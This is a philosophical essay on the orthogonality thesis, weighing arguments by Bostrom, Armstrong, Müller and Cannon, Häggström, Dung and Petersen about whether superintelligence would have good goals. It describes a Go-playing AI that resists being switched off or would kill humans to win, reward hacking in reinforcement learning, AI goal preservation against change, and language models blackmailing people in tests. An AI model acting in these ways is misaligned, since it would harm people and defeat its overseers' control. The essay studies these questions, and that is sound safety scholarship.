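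A superintelligence could be useful in ethics even if there are no moral truths for it to discover. Bostrom suggests asking it to estimate how we would evaluate an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This is a question about people, so it could have an answer even if moral realism is false. It might have more than one, though, because two people could think for a thousand years and still disagree.

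Good judgement may also need feeling or experience. Someone who has never been afraid could know that a cancer diagnosis frightens people, describe how frightened people behave, and still underestimate how bad the fear is. A fairly convincing reply is that people can gain this knowledge by listening to those who have had the experience. A male midwife can be very good at his job, and a machine could read far more accounts of illness than any doctor. But perhaps a person who has been afraid also cares more about other people's fear, and it is less clear that reading would make a machine care more.

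### Cleverness, wisdom and the orthogonality thesis

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find and carry out the means to an aim, which he calls admirable when the aim is good and villainy when it is bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but requires good aims, which he thinks people acquire through upbringing and practice. A clever brother who wanted Maria never to find out could intercept the letter, but a practically wise brother wouldn't want to. So intelligence includes ethics if the word means practical wisdom, but not if it means cleverness.

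Aristotle also thought that wickedness distorts people's view of what is worth aiming at. He would therefore have put a thoroughly wicked person in the bottom row of the table, with those who judge badly.

Instrumental intelligence is close to what Aristotle called cleverness, and it is the kind of intelligence meant in the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's thesis is that an agent of nearly any intelligence "could in principle" have "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

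The words "possible" and "in principle" also limit the thesis. It could be true even if nine out of ten superintelligences turned out to be kind, because it doesn't require all combinations to be equally likely. Nor does it require that engineers could easily give a system whatever goal they liked.

The thesis also doesn't restrict how well an agent can judge moral questions. A system whose only final goal was to make paperclips could write the best essay ever written on what doctors owe Maria, if a hospital offered it steel in exchange. It would be an excellent moral reasoner with a terrible goal, which puts it in the top right-hand cell of the table.

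Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is easiest to accept for followers of David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He applies the same reasoning to moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, since a system might plan superbly but lack whatever ability it takes to understand those facts. The thesis would still hold in that case, but the system would not be an excellent moral reasoner.

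### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong begins his defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* by noting that scientists' morals have been "all over the map". He contrasts the humanitarian Charles Darwin with men such as Shirō Ishii, a Japanese army doctor who ran lethal experiments on prisoners. These examples prove that high intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness in people, but they can't show whether intelligence and goodness tend to go together, because anyone could pick a dozen famous names to suggest almost any pattern.

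Armstrong argues mainly about what kinds of agents could exist. He defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that highly intelligent agents can have nearly any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complicated to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this has to say that there is some ordinary goal that no highly effective system could have. A society that desperately wanted to build one with that goal would then have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, which Armstrong finds very hard to believe.

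A critic might reply that although a less intelligent system could have any goal, goals improve as a system becomes superintelligent. Armstrong answers with an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose a machine of ordinary human intelligence has the goal of keeping Maria from ever learning about her risk. It could ask the oracle about a thousand possible plans and follow the one most likely to work. Together, the machine and the oracle would be a superintelligent system with a bad goal. A kind oracle might refuse to help, but Armstrong's argument fails only if every possible oracle would refuse, whether out of kindness or for another reason.

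Some people would still refuse to call such a system intelligent. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a post on an online forum, argues that the ability to tell what is valuable from what is worthless is part of what intelligence means. People can define the word that way, but doing so would not make a system that could outplan every government any safer.

Armstrong makes a strong case that clever systems with bad goals are possible. He leaves out the debate about moral realism because experiments can't settle it at present. He also doesn't estimate how often the methods companies use would produce such a system.

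### Two senses of intelligence in one argument

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but doubt that it supports the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Someone could realistically build superintelligent AI, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
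3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think the first premise is plausible only if it is about general intelligence, the kind people have, and the second only if it is about instrumental intelligence. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in two different senses.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could eventually wonder whether it was worth doing. A system far more intelligent than people should be able to wonder about this too, so they see no reason to expect that it could have just any goal.

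Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. A program that only looks for good moves in Go considers nothing except the board, however strong it is. To threaten humanity, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. It would then be considering what is relevant beyond the game, as an adult playing chess with a small child does when she decides that the child's fun matters more than winning.

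Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superintelligent Go player might have. The usual argument works only if the player thinks that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Apparently, the player also must not think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing someone hurts them and is therefore best avoided. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction between thoughts arbitrary. They ask why a system that can work out what is relevant to its task wouldn't notice that it could also question the task.

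They still think purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they admit that someone may find a better argument for existential risk.

### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and still have good reason to keep it, because it can only compare goals by the standard of its current one. Suppose a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a million, it will keep its goal.

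He allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker agrees to care about ecosystems. It might also offer 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker agrees. The paperclip maker would then change its goal, because that would produce more paperclips.

Häggström also thinks the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary is easy to explain. A superintelligent Go player could consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games of Go won, the thought is false, and an intelligent system should reject it, as it should any false claim. If "utility" means human happiness, the system could agree that the thought is true and keep pursuing its own goal, because that goal isn't human happiness.

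Dung makes the same point more directly. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of goals, but not necessarily of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them.

People seem to change their final goals, so Häggström and Dung both need to explain why a machine wouldn't. Häggström suggests that people are confused about what they want. Dung compares a machine's final goal to human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This comparison is weak, because people can have a drive without acting on it. Some hunger strikers still feel hungry but starve themselves to death for a cause.

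Dung's other answer is better. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, engineers choose a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. They can train a capable system to pursue almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some systems have learned to move in circles in a video game, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung acknowledges that this may not extend to all the abilities a superintelligence would need, or to systems trained in other ways.

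Müller and Cannon also invited criticism on an online forum. One reader imagined that kidnappers had locked up everyone on Earth and would torture them forever unless white won a game of Go in a simulated world, where all the other characters were unconscious. Anyone who believed this would bribe the black player, seek power and ignore complaints about dishonourable play. The example illustrates how an intelligent person could become as single-minded as the Go machine. But this person has an excellent moral reason to win, so the example doesn't show that someone could reflect carefully and still not care about ethics.

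Another reader offered AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, as an example of a superintelligence that never changes its goal. Someone else replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals, and the authors added that they make the same point in their paper. That seems a fair answer, since they are asking what happens to minds that can reason about their goals.

Others doubted that reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusions. Two nationalists from rival countries might each still prefer their own country after becoming far more intelligent. The authors said they were assuming that the results of reflection wouldn't be random. A critic pointed out that a machine might conclude, without any randomness, that humans are evil. The authors answered that they were testing one argument for existential risk, not trying to prove that there is no risk. They also admitted that they had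 no theory of whether an agent must keep some goal fixed in order to judge its other goals.

Häggström's argument depends on that point, so the admission seriously weakens their case. His reply and Dung's show that the argument about existential risk can use a single, broad sense of intelligence, because a mind that can question its goals doesn't have to change them. But both replies work best for a system with one definite final goal. Bostrom said in 2003 that similar reasoning need not apply to people, who have many competing desires and may have no top goal. Today's language models may be more like people in this respect. In some tests, for example, a model's willingness to blackmail someone depended on the name of the character it was playing. Reflection could change such a system's goals, making them better or worse.

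### Moral truths and the motive to follow them

If moral realism is true, a reflective machine might have a better standard for comparing goals than its current goal. Whether it would use that standard depends partly on whether motivational internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement is linked to motivation, is also true.

| | Internalism is true | Internalism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Realism is true | A system that sincerely judges correctly is somewhat motivated to do what is right | A system could know exactly what is right and be indifferent to it |
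| Realism is false | A system is somewhat motivated to follow its own moral judgements, which may be nothing like ours | A system could describe human morality perfectly and be indifferent to it |

Only the combination of realism and internalism gives much reason to expect that intelligence alone would produce good goals. Even then, an intelligent system would have to be able to discover the moral truths, and its motivation to follow them would have to outweigh its other motives. Häggström calls the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that his argument about keeping goals fails if they are all true.

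Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% favoured internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, around 27% would favour both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

He also argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone. Internalists usually deny that amoralists, who understand morality but don't care about it, are making a sincere moral judgment when they call killing wrong. Internalists could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way wouldn't stop it.

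This is a good reply to anyone who expects internalism to make intelligent machines kind. A realist could still insist that a real superintelligence would make sincere moral judgements, because otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. But then the claim that it would be moral depends on a demanding definition of superintelligence, and engineers might build something just as powerful that doesn't meet it.

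Objective morality might also be bad for people. According to Häggström, Bostrom considered what would happen if the moral truth were that pleasure is all that matters. A moral superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested leaving the Milky Way to people.

Häggström doubts the Tall Order, the idea that intelligence brings good goals, but gives it some probability. To use invented figures, if it had a 20% chance of being true and would then make superintelligence harmless, and the risk of catastrophe were otherwise 10%, the overall risk would be 8% (0.8 × 10%). That possibility would be mildly reassuring, but no reason to stop worrying about a system's goals.

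### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a more hopeful argument that doesn't depend on moral realism. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is a vague goal. It leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to hold. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is.

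Petersen argues that a system can learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well its beliefs and possible goals fit together. This responds to the objection that such learning is impossible because whatever standard the system learns by would seem to be its real goal. People seem to do something like this. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, for example, we think he has improved his goals and not just changed them.

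Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen borrows the example of a woman called Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays but minds it very much when Tuesday comes. To save money on anaesthetic, she books surgery for a Tuesday, and then has to hire thugs to drag her there. Her plans are incoherent because she treats her future self as an enemy. A coherent planner would cooperate with its future selves.

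A program can copy itself or build a successor, which blurs the line between its future self and someone else. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would therefore treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own. It would also try to understand what its designers wanted. If they told it to make paperclips, for example, they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Since its designers' goals are connected to other people's, it would look for a coherent way to take account of everyone's goals. Petersen says this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

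The early steps are persuasive. A system that had to work out what "paperclip" meant would probably learn a lot about what people want. The last step is much weaker, because learning what someone wants doesn't require caring about everyone else. A new employee can work out what her boss means by "cut costs" without caring whether the cleaners keep their jobs. Petersen himself mentions the objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible.

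He also accepts that a superintelligence might have a goal simple enough for engineers to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. It would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and he thinks we would be in serious trouble.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument has roughly six steps, and the chance that all six are correct is about 30% if each is 82% likely given the ones before it (0.82^6 ≈ 0.30). If the last step had only a one-in-three chance and the others stayed at 82%, the total would fall to about 12%.
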